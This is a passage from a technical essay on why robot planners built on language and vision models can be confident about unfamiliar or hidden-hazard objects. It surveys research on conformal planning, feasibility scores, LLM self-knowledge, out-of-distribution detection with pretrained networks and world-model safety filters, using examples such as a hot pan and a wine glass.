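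Ren and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the planner fully describes the relevant objects and that the robot can execute whatever the planner proposes. They wanted the calibration in later versions to include uncertainty from the perception system and the policy. The published guarantee therefore doesn't cover physical failures. The hot pan violates both assumptions, because the text omits the heat and the policy has never handled it successfully.

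A language model can spot the hazard in the microwave instruction from the words "metal bowl" and "microwave" alone, because metal bowls are dangerous in microwaves. The words "pan" and "rack" don't reveal a hazard, because most pans are safe to pick up.

### Adding a score for feasibility

One response is to give the planner a second number for whether an action is possible. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply KnowNo's score for each option by such a number:

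new score = *f*(*x*, *y*) · *a*(*y*)

They propose three ways to get the feasibility *a*(*y*):

- Check the option against the list of objects in the scene. The value is 1 if every object it mentions is on the list, and 0 otherwise.
- Run an image-recognition model on the camera picture and average its probabilities that the mentioned objects are there.
- Ask the language model whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene, and use the probability of the answer "True".

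For the pan on the counter, the list check gives 1 and the image-recognition version gives a high value. The image-recognition version builds in premise 2, because the better the system recognises the pan, the higher the score for grabbing it. Both checks were meant to catch plans involving objects the language model had made up, and neither measures the robot's skill.

In Mullen and Manocha's example, the question about safety lowers the score for putting the metal bowl in the microwave enough to remove that option. Here, recognising an object makes the planner less confident, because the model can draw on text about what metal does in a microwave. That counts against the general form of premise 2. The question would help with the pan only if the scene description mentioned heat or the model inferred that the pan might be hot. The pan option's score of 0.93 would fall below the cut-off of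 0.30 only if the model put the chance that the action is possible and safe below about 0.32. The set of options would then be empty, and the robot would ask, since it acts only when exactly one option remains.

In real-world tests on the kinds of task KnowNo used, LAP needed over 33% less human help than earlier methods at a success rate of 70%. This gain does not come from any record of what the robot has handled.

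An earlier planner, SayCan, did use such a record. Mullen and Manocha describe it as combining the language model's preference with the output of value functions, which are learned estimates of how useful an action would be in the current setting. They decided against this approach because it is extremely difficult to train reliable value functions for every action a home robot might need. So premise 3 describes a common way to build planners, but a designer can avoid it by taking on that training.

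### Asking a model whether it will succeed

KnowNo prompts a planner to identify the correct step. The prompt could instead include the robot's history and request an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed.

The best evidence on how well language models predict their own success comes from programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models.

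In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine jobs in a row and kept all earlier offers and results in the prompt. The model earned a dollar for each job it accepted and solved, and lost a dollar for each one it accepted and failed. They chose the jobs so that the model could solve about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the jobs by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. After nine rounds, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

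The successful models mostly became more cautious in general, and only slightly better at picking out the jobs they would fail. If planners behave the same way, a log of broken glasses in the prompt might make a robot ask more often about everything, including sponges. The analogy is loose, though, because a coding model carries out its own plan, whereas a planner would have to predict how well a separate policy performs. All the models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

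Experiments on physical tasks are scarcer. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the stated confidence of agents in Minecraft, a video game in which an agent gathers materials and builds things. They asked for confidence in words because many of the leading commercial models do not provide the token probabilities that KnowNo's scoring needs. On 30 tasks, the agents rated separately how sure they were of what they saw and of what they planned to do. Prompts that made the model reason step by step brought its confidence closer to its success rate.

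Yu and colleagues' Minecraft agents struggled most when several explanations fit the same observation. A pan that could be hot or cold presents the same ambiguity. But tests in Minecraft can't show whether a planner would misjudge a real gripper, since the game has no slippery handles or half-full bottles.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies policies rather than planners, describes the question of whether VLAs are calibrated as largely unaddressed. A calibrated robot would succeed on 95% of the attempts in which it expresses 95% confidence. The paper found that averaging a VLA's confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction consistently reduced calibration error, which suggests that some of the error came from wording, as with KnowNo's odd names for bowls.

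*CalVLA* (2026) points out that a VLA learns to imitate demonstrated actions but not to judge whether an attempt will work, so a robot can keep issuing confident actions after it has missed its grasp. *CalVLA* addresses this by training the policy on the outcomes of attempts, so that its confidence ranks successful attempts above failed ones. That confidence depends on what happened when a robot acted, but it belongs to the policy, and a planner that has already chosen the hot pan would not take it into account unless a designer connected the two.

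Some researchers have tried to build familiarity into the planner's own score. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) separates uncertainty caused by an unclear instruction from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar task. It measures familiarity with random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network copies well on inputs like those it trained on and poorly on others, so its error can serve as a novelty signal. But if the training tasks include written plans about wine glasses that no robot carried out, a robot's first wine glass will look familiar. Other designs apply conformal prediction to a VLM that checks a policy's candidate actions, as in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), or let the planner declare the policy incapable of the task.

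### How a language model registers a familiar name

The case for premise 2 has so far relied on planners' outputs. Research on the internals of language models suggests a possible mechanism, since some models have features that respond to whether a name is familiar.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looked at the last token of each name. For every feature they computed

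separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

Across all four types of entity, one feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active almost only on unknown names, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running. Each feature corresponds to a direction *d* in the model's internal activity *x*, and adding a multiple of that direction strengthens it:

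*x*ₙₑw = *x* + α*d*

Researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the model so that it could no longer produce that feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up facts about him when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

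Researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in 2025, in which the model declines to answer by default and features for a known answer suppress that refusal. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026), which discusses that work, these features can misfire, and the model then invents an answer. A familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

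### Familiar names and wrong answers

The Bielik study measured how far familiarity and correct answers can diverge in four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The four had 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, the study compared 42 famous names with 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what each was.

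Before the model wrote any of its answer, the study measured how concentrated its internal activity was. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i* in one layer, then

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ²  and  concentration = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

The concentration is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity, and close to 0 if thousands share it equally. The study also used a second measure of spread, the entropy of the *p*ᵢ, and reported the better of the two. It gives its results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The results for athletes were:

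| Bielik model | Telling famous from invented names (AUROC) | Famous athletes described correctly, strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95% | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 98% | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 97% | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activity separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it described no famous athlete correctly under strict marking. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credit him with a world championship he never won. Some answers failed strict marking because the 64-token limit cut them short, which is one reason for the lenient column. A single family of language models did all the marking, so the exact counts are less reliable than the trend.

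The signal also separated famous names from obscure real ones at 96–100%, so it was not just a reaction to odd spellings. But among the famous athletes, neither measure of spread reliably separated correct answers from wrong ones. Checking five answers to the same question for consistency worked better, with an AUROC of 78–87% across all the athletes.

A planner could use a consistency check of that kind by generating several plans and looking for disagreement, but this would not be enough alone. Ren and colleagues tried a version in which the planner answered 20 times with different worked examples in its prompt, and in some scenarios it never chose the correct step. Twenty answers about a pan could all agree and still be wrong because the planner was missing the same fact each time.

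The Bielik models also rarely declined to answer. Their 2,520 answers about athletes included two refusals and one hedged reply, although two-thirds of the answers were about people who were obscure or did not exist. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model similar in size to the largest Bielik, received the same prompts and refused all five times when asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones, and 7 of the famous ones. The study concludes that Bielik fails to decline because of how its developers tuned it.

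### From names to objects

These experiments concern facts about named people, places and works, so they bear only indirectly on how a robot handles objects. Neither study tested common nouns such as "pan". Such words presumably register as familiar, because they appear so often in text. If so, the features would respond the same way to a hot pan and a cold one, because the word is the same for both. They would be a mechanism for semantic familiarity but would carry no information about interaction familiarity.

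It is less certain that such features raise a planner's confidence. In the experiments, the features controlled whether a model answered a question or declined. KnowNo's planner has no option to decline. The closest is "an option not listed here", whose score might depend on different features. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts.

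The Bielik result supports the more modest claim that even within text, where a model has had the relevant training, recognising a name is poor evidence that it will get the details right. Recognising a pan should be even weaker evidence that the robot can lift it, because lifting depends on a policy that the planner has no access to.

The Gemma-4 result shows that a model can decline selectively when it meets something unfamiliar. Those refusals relied on pretraining, which leaves a trace in the model of which names were common in its text. The right tuning can turn that trace into a refusal. But pretraining leaves no record of what a particular robot's arm has done, so tuning a planner to decline when a *task* is unfamiliar would require that information from another source. Whether a prompt alone can make a planner abstain sensibly is a separate question.

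Researchers could test the link between recognition and confidence by strengthening the unknown-name feature on the word "pan" while an open model scores the five options, and seeing whether "an option not listed here" scores higher. If it did, familiarity with the word would be part of the reason for the 0.93. If the scores didn't change, the planner's confidence would come from something else, such as the clear wording of the request.

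## When novelty detectors miss objects known from pretraining

Another part of Premise 2 is that recognition keeps a robot's novelty scores low. A novelty detector usually works from the camera image alone, so it could flag a wine glass as novel even while the planner is confident about where to put it. Whether web pretraining prevents that flag depends on how the detector computes its score.

Most of the evidence comes from image classification, not robotics. In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on a set of known classes, then test it on a mix of images from those classes and new ones. A good detector ranks images from the new classes as more novel than images from the known ones, and AUROC measures how often it does so.

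### Two ways to score an image

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers called a *feature vector*, *z*. Each number is the activity of one feature, which responds to some pattern in the picture, such as a curved rim. A classifier adds up these activities separately for each known class *i*:

ℓᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · *z*ⱼ

Here *z*ⱼ is the activity of feature *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of that feature for class *i*. A further step turns these sums, called *logits*, into probabilities that add up to 1. A confidence-based detector takes the highest probability,

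confidence(*x*) = maxᵢ *p*(*y* = *i* | *x*)

and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used this score because novel images tend to have a lower maximum.

Suppose the known classes are mugs, plates and bowls, and the threshold is 0.70 (all numbers here are invented). If a wine glass resembles none of them, its logits might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The highest probability is 0.39, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags the glass as novel. But if the glass's round rim activates the features that count towards "mug", the logits might be 5, 1 and 1. The highest probability is then 0.96, so the detector doesn't flag the glass and treats it as a mug.

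The other common approach ignores the classes and compares feature vectors directly. The detector stores the vectors of some reference images, scales all vectors to length 1, finds the *k*-th closest to the new image, and measures

*d*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*ₖ‖

where *z*ₖ is that neighbour's vector. A large distance means that the reference set contains little like the new image. A related score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image lies from the centre of the nearest known class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.

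### Missing features and new ones

Both scores can use only the features that the network has learned. The *familiarity hypothesis*, from 2022, follows from this limit and holds that deep networks detect novelty through the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A pattern for which the network has no feature adds nothing to the sum in the formula for ℓᵢ. A wine glass looks novel only because it fails to activate the features that mugs and plates normally activate.

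The hypothesis predicts two mistakes. If a tea towel covers half of a mug, fewer of the mug's usual features activate, which may cause a false alarm. If a wine glass stands next to a mug, the mug alone can keep the highest logit high, so the detector misses the glass. For crowded counters, a designer would do better to have the system locate each object first and score it separately.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, give an example where rockets are the only normal class and aeroplanes get anomaly scores that are too low, because the network places them close to rockets. The researchers added a second score for the parts of an image that the network's features fail to explain. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks, although AUROC did not rise by as much as three points on any of eight datasets compared with the best all-round earlier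 method.

If web pretraining has given a network features for stems, thin rims and clear glass, the wine glass will activate many of them. Whether the detector flags the glass as novel then depends on which classes it uses. If one of them is "wine glass", that class's logit will be high and the detector won't flag it. Premise 2 describes this case, which arises when a detector relies on a model's confidence in naming an object.

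If the classes cover only objects the robot has handled, the features for stems and clear glass may have weights near zero for all of them. Whether the alarm goes off then depends on how many features the wine glass shares with a mug. Categories similar to known classes should be the hardest to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this a "familiarity trap" and found that classifiers tend to confuse such categories with known ones at high confidence.

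In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) studied the features that a classifier discards by giving them near-zero weights. For one class in a modern pretrained network, members had an average logit of 8.96. The unknown images that the network most confidently put in that class averaged 8.14, so the logit barely separated the two groups. Their feature vectors looked clearly different, but many of the differing features had little weight in the classification. A score that also compared the full feature vectors with the class average gave 0.65 for members and 0.37 for the unknown images. So a pretrained network can contain evidence that an object is novel even when its confidence doesn't reflect it.

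### Novel images that resemble the pretraining data

*Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network can recognize images as novel when they resemble its pretraining data in both appearance and class but belong to none of the known classes in its later task. An image of a wine glass fits this description if the pretraining data includes wine glasses and the robot's list of known objects does not.

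The main experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The team froze each network and trained only a final classification layer on the known classes, a cheap and common method called *linear probing*. There were four known sets:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes;
- Caltech-101, which contains photographs of general objects;
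- Food-101, which contains photographs of dishes.

For novel images that overlapped with pretraining, the team used held-out pictures from 30 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-30) and a second set from 20 classes. They removed any class that also appeared in the known set. For comparison, they used novel images unlike the pretraining data, including low-resolution scenes from the iSUN dataset.

The networks differed in how they had learned from ImageNet. Supervised pretraining uses the class labels, while self-supervised methods such as DINO, iBOT and MoCo v2 use only the images. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the confidence-based detector gave these results for two network designs of similar size, ViT-S and ResNet-50:

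| Network and pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, iSUN as novel | AUROC, ImageNet-30 as novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.7% | 75.2% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 78.8% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 78.2% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 68.0% | 49.2% |

DINO was slightly better than the supervised ViT-S at classifying known images and at detecting the iSUN scenes, but its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was not far above chance. The supervised network, by contrast, scored 14 points higher on ImageNet-30 than on iSUN. The two novel sets also differ in resolution and content, so comparing one network's scores across the two sets is less reliable than comparing the two networks on the same set. Even so, overlap with pretraining clearly does not always prevent a detector from recognizing an object as novel.

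A histogram of the scores, with CIFAR-10 as the known set, shows that the self-supervised networks had almost the same confidence on known images as the supervised network, but were also highly confident about many of the novel ones. Newer scores computed from the same classifier did not reliably help. For MoCo v2 with CIFAR-100, four of them gave AUROCs between 17% and 41%, which means they usually ranked novel images as *more* familiar than known ones. A fifth, DICE, which removes weak signals before scoring, reached 64% for MoCo v2 and 97% for SwAV, another self-supervised method.

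Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to *linear separability*, which is how easily a flat boundary in feature space can separate one class from the rest. Supervised pretraining pulls pictures of the same class together. If wine glasses are one of its classes, they form a tight cluster, which probably lies outside the region of any known class. Self-supervised pretraining does not group pictures by class, so the wine glasses spread out, and some fall well inside the region for "mug", where the classifier is confident.

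The team illustrated this account with a drawing because the usual two-dimensional plots of features do not show the boundaries. The account is therefore an interpretation of the results, but one comparison supports it. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, SwAV scored 15 points below the supervised network on ImageNet-30. The two scored about the same on iNaturalist, whose photographs look like ImageNet's but come from other classes. MoCo v2 was still 14 points behind the supervised network on iNaturalist, so overlapping classes can't explain all of its weakness.

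The result for CLIP matters more for robots, since many VLMs take their image features from a network of this kind. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images, so Miyai and colleagues treat most natural photographs as overlapping with its pretraining data. When CIFAR-100 images counted as known and ImageNet-30 images as novel, a linear probe on CLIP had an AUROC of 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for a supervised network of the same design. CLIP still classified the known images more accurately than the supervised network did.

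OpenCLIP, pretrained on the much larger LAION-2B, reached 73.5%, which is better than CLIP. This doesn't support the simple prediction that detection gets steadily worse with more web data, though it is a single comparison between networks from different developers.

### Distance without class boundaries

If the boundaries cause the problem, a detector can work without using them. Miyai and colleagues kept the frozen features and measured each image's distance to the *k*-th nearest training image from the known classes. On ImageNet-30, again with CIFAR-100 as the known set, AUROC rose from 56.6% to 100.0% for DINO, from 49.2% to 100.0% for MoCo v2, and from 68.0% to just under 100% for CLIP.

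These scores may be inflated because the two sets of images differ in sharpness. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the team enlarged them to 224 pixels, which leaves them blurry. ImageNet pictures are sharp, so a detector could separate the two sets by blur alone. Caltech-101 is a fairer test because it contains ordinary photographs. On that dataset, the distance score raised DINO from 94.7% to 97.9% and CLIP from 86.4% to 90.4%, but made almost no difference to the supervised ViT-S, which was already at 98.6%. The distance score therefore still helps on ordinary photographs, but much less than it did on CIFAR.

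Distance did worse than confidence when both sets contained small, blurry pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, four ResNet-50 networks scored 85–88% using confidence and 77–84% using distance. Miyai and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks may lack information about images so unlike their pretraining data. Distance may also have done worse because blur no longer distinguished the sets. ViM, a score that combines features with logits, worked well in both situations, scoring about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30.

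### Experiments in which pretraining helped

Earlier studies had concluded that pretraining improves novelty detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned the whole network on the known classes. Compared with training from scratch, this raised average AUROC from 69.4% to 83.1% with CIFAR-100 as the known set, and from 91.5% to 94.5% with CIFAR-10. It also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy, with the typical gap on CIFAR-100 falling from 13.3 to 3.6 percentage points.

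In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, both of which contain animals and vehicles. The previous best AUROC was about 85%, and a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k reached 96% with the Mahalanobis distance. One of the researchers tried the task by eye and also scored about 96%. Pretraining alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a smaller ResNet-based network with the same pretraining reached only 81.7%.

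The three studies tested different things:

| Study | Part trained on the known classes | Novel images | Overlap with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whole network | Noise, textures, scenes and others | No shared images |
| Fort and colleagues | Whole network | CIFAR-10 | Similar classes, different image quality |
| Miyai and colleagues | Final layer only | Held-out ImageNet photographs | Similar classes and appearance |

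A detector that flags random noise may still miss a wine glass. The result from Fort and colleagues is more relevant, because ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues identified 153 related classes in ImageNet's standard set of 1,000. If familiarity with a *class* were enough to stop a detector from flagging its images, the detector should have missed the novel images, but it still flagged them. Miyai and colleagues reply that such low-resolution pictures are too unlike the pretraining images to count as familiar.

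When Miyai and colleagues trained the whole network with CIFAR-10 as the known set, DINO's AUROC on ImageNet-30 rose from 80.0% to 99.1%, almost matching supervised pretraining. They attribute the gain to forgetting, since further training erases some of what the network had learned about the novel objects. A separate planner keeps its pretrained VLM unchanged, so it is closer to the experiments with a frozen network.

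The two sides agree that labels in pretraining helped detection. Fort and colleagues compared DINO with a supervised network that they had stopped training early, so that both classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. DINO scored 88.8% on detection and the supervised network 93.1%.

Larger vision models strengthen the case for measuring distance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and applied the nearest-neighbour score without any further training. The known set was all of ImageNet-1K. They set the threshold to accept 95% of known images and counted how many novel images also passed:

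| Model, without further training | Average over four standard novel sets | Two sets designed to be harder |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance | 29.3% | 8.9% |
| A CLIP-type model with its best score | 54.2% | 77.2% |

The harder sets contain images that closely resemble known classes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the CLIP-type model did badly on them because captions describe an image only as a whole, and training on them doesn't make a network retain fine detail. DINOv2 learned from images alone, as DINO did, yet it was by far the best of the models they tested. This fits Miyai and colleagues' finding that self-supervised features are good enough for detecting novelty when the detector does not depend on class boundaries.

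Further training on the known classes made DINOv2 worse on three of the four standard sets, so the benefit that Hendrycks and Fort found does not extend to every large model. If even the best result, 29.3%, held in a kitchen, a robot would mistake almost three in ten new objects for known ones.

### One wine glass, two reference sets

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the known classes, and "novel" meant anything outside them. A robot's designers have to decide for themselves what counts as novel. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which kinds of novel data matter. For a household robot, what matters is presumably anything it has not handled.

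Suppose a robot's camera sees a wine glass, and a pretrained network turns the image into a feature vector of length 1. For two such vectors, the distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

*d* = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

The detector uses the fifth-nearest neighbour and sounds an alarm if *d* is above 0.50. The same image gives opposite answers with two reference sets (the cosines are invented):

| Reference set | Fifth-nearest neighbour | cos θ | Distance | Alarm? |
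|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned web images | Another wine glass | 0.98 | 0.20 | No |
| The robot's demonstrations | A mug | 0.55 | 0.95 | Yes |

Both rows use the same network, image and threshold, but the detector misses the wine glass only when the web images are the reference set. Web pretraining even helps in the second row, because a network with good features for stems and clear glass can distinguish a wine glass from a mug.

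Pooling the two sets would not be a compromise. Adding images to a reference set can only bring the fifth-nearest neighbour closer or leave it where it was:

*d*(*x*; robot + web) ≤ *d*(*x*; robot)

With a fixed threshold, adding web images can therefore remove alarms but never create one. It would also take much more storage. If each vector has 768 four-byte numbers, the vectors for 1,000 hours of demonstrations at one image per second take up about 11 gigabytes, while those for all of LAION-5B would take up about 18 terabytes.

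Few designers would build that second store, but a detector can use web data as its reference set without storing any of it. If its score is a VLM's confidence in the name "wine glass", the score is high because the pretraining data contained many wine glasses, regardless of what the robot's demonstrations contained. Premise 2 holds for this design but fails for detectors that measure distance from the demonstrations, as some detectors inside robot policies do.

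A pretrained model's knowledge of object names can also make a novelty detector more sensitive. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the novel classes, with no example pictures, and reached an AUROC of 94.8% with CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one. A designer could list household objects that appear in no demonstration and have the robot ask for help whenever CLIP matches an object to that list, so that recognizing a wine glass would trigger the request. Someone has to compile the list, though, and CLIP might match an object left off it to the name of something the robot has handled.

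Using the robot's own data leaves two problems. The first is that video contains many near-copies of the same view, so one ten-second demonstration with a wine glass could supply all five nearest neighbours, and the detector would treat wine glasses as familiar after a single attempt. The second is that this would happen even if the attempt failed. A stricter detector would count only neighbours from different, successful demonstrations.

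The other problem is that objects with similar features can need different handling. Suppose the robot has carried hundreds of water bottles, and a bottle of drain cleaner has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with its fifth-nearest neighbour among them. The distance is 0.45, just under the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm. A hot pan could be even closer to the cold pans in the robot's demonstrations, because heat may not change how the pan looks.

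## Heat, contents and fragility that the camera does not show

Some physical properties matter for safe handling but don't show in an ordinary image. These *hidden properties* include temperature, the contents of an opaque bottle, and cracks too fine for the camera to resolve. A detector that uses the robot's own demonstrations as its reference set can flag an unfamiliar wine glass, but it can't compare properties that are missing from the image.

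### Two pans, one image

Suppose a pan just off the hob and a cold pan give exactly the same photograph. Call the photographs *x*₁ and *x*₂, and write *s*(*x*, *R*) for any score calculated from an image *x* and a reference set *R*. Since *x*₁ = *x*₂,

*s*(*x*₁, *R*) = *s*(*x*₂, *R*) for every *R*

Adding a thousand demonstrations with hot pans to *R* might lower both novelty scores, but they would still be equal. A standard result called the data processing inequality extends this to photographs that differ slightly:

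*I*(*Y*; *s*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Here *X* is the image, *Y* is whether the pan is dangerous, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Processing an image can lose information about heat but can't add any.

A robot that can't see the difference between a hot pan and a cold one can still be careful, but it has to be equally careful with both. If one pan in twenty is hot, a robot that asks about every pan asks 19 needless questions for each useful one. Real photographs often contain clues, such as steam or a lit hob, and an earlier video frame may show someone taking the pan off the heat. How many needless questions the robot can avoid depends on how much it can infer from such clues.

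### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm on two cooking tasks. They used world models, which learn to predict what a robot will observe after an action. These models compress each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how an action will change that state. A classifier then labels each latent state safe or unsafe.

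In older designs, an engineer lists the variables that matter, so a robot without a thermometer can still track its uncertainty about temperature. A world model learns its own variables from its training data. If temperature never shows up in that data, the latent state may not represent it.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two resulting problems:

- An *estimation gap* exists when the robot's observations can't establish whether it is violating a safety constraint now. A colour image may not show that a pan has overheated.
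- A *prediction gap* exists when a failure is observable once it happens, but the earlier observations don't allow a reliable prediction. A colour image shows spilt rice, but not whether an opaque bottle is full before the robot tips it.

### Wax on a hotplate

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below about 72°C. The team used a colour camera and an infrared camera to record 180 demonstrations of lifting the pan. They then trained one world model on the colour images alone and another on both the colour and infrared images.

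Each world model had a safety filter, which overrides the robot's planned action when it predicts danger. The filter learns a value

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min{ *r*, max *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) }

where *z* is the latent state, *a* the action, *r* the classifier's safety score now, and *z*′ the next state. The maximum is over the next action *a*′. *Q* is therefore the worst safety score the robot will meet if it takes action *a* and then acts as safely as it can. If *Q* for the planned action is too low, the filter substitutes the action with the highest *Q*.

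The robot planned to leave the pan on the hotplate. With the filter that included infrared, it lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the colour-only filter, it failed to do so in 85% of trials.

The team measured the wax's temperature by its brightness in the infrared image, with 0.75 as the limit. The colour-only filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.587, so it often acted early enough, but its substitute action usually left the pan where it was. In one test, the filter's world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If the filter had called a person instead of choosing another action, the robot might have got help, although the timing would have been erratic.

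A simulation by the same team shows how a filter can learn the wrong response. A vehicle heats up inside a hot disc and cools outside it, but the colour images show overheating only after the vehicle leaves. A filter that used only colour images kept the vehicle inside the disc, where the overheating never became visible. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle out before it overheated.

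### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second task, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. It counted as a spill if more than five grains visibly left the bottle. One world model used only a colour camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger.

The team ran 50 trials with a filled bottle and recorded each model's prediction for the short sequence of movements, or *action chunk*, that caused the spill. The colour-only model predicted a spill chance below 20% for more than half of these chunks, while the model with touch did so for only one.

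This case matches the argument's silent alarm better than the wax does, because the warning number stayed low just before the failure. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since the colour-only model predicted safety outcomes correctly 98.2% of the time on held-out recordings, compared with 98.5% with touch.

### Measuring what an image reveals

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each sensor reveals about the current safety label, using mutual information:

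*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label *Y*, or how uncertain it is before *X* is observed. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between the two, divided by *H*(*Y*), is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label.

The exact value is hard to calculate, so the team trained a simple classifier on the world model's encoding of each observation and used its errors to estimate a lower bound:

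*I*(*Y*; *X*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*P*, *Q*)

*H*(*P*, *Q*) is the classifier's cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the true label a lower probability. Here *Q* is the classifier's probability, not the safety filter's value.

| Task and sensor | Information, as a share of *H*(*Y*) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
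| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |

The colour camera seems to do fairly well on wax by ordinary accuracy, but when violations are rare, a classifier can score well by calling nearly everything safe. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

The gap between 0.221 and 0.801 probably overstates infrared's advantage, because the team derived the wax labels from the infrared images. The wax figures also come from only 40 recordings, and the team kept only a tenth of those for the final evaluation. The 0.221 is a lower bound for one encoder, so a better encoder might extract more from the same pictures.

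The colour camera scored 0.962 on rice despite its poor predictions because the measure covers only whether rice has spilled *now*, which a colour image shows well. The measure can therefore detect an estimation gap but not a prediction gap.

### Missing sensors or web pretraining?

Web pretraining can't be blamed for the result of the wax experiment, because the team trained the image encoder from scratch on the robot's recordings.

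Both models in the rice experiment used a pretrained image encoder, DINOv3-S, a later relative of DINO. Adding touch removed nearly all the overconfident predictions, so the missing sensor explains most of the failure here. Neither experiment compared encoders with and without web pretraining on the same sensors, so they can't rule out an effect from pretraining.

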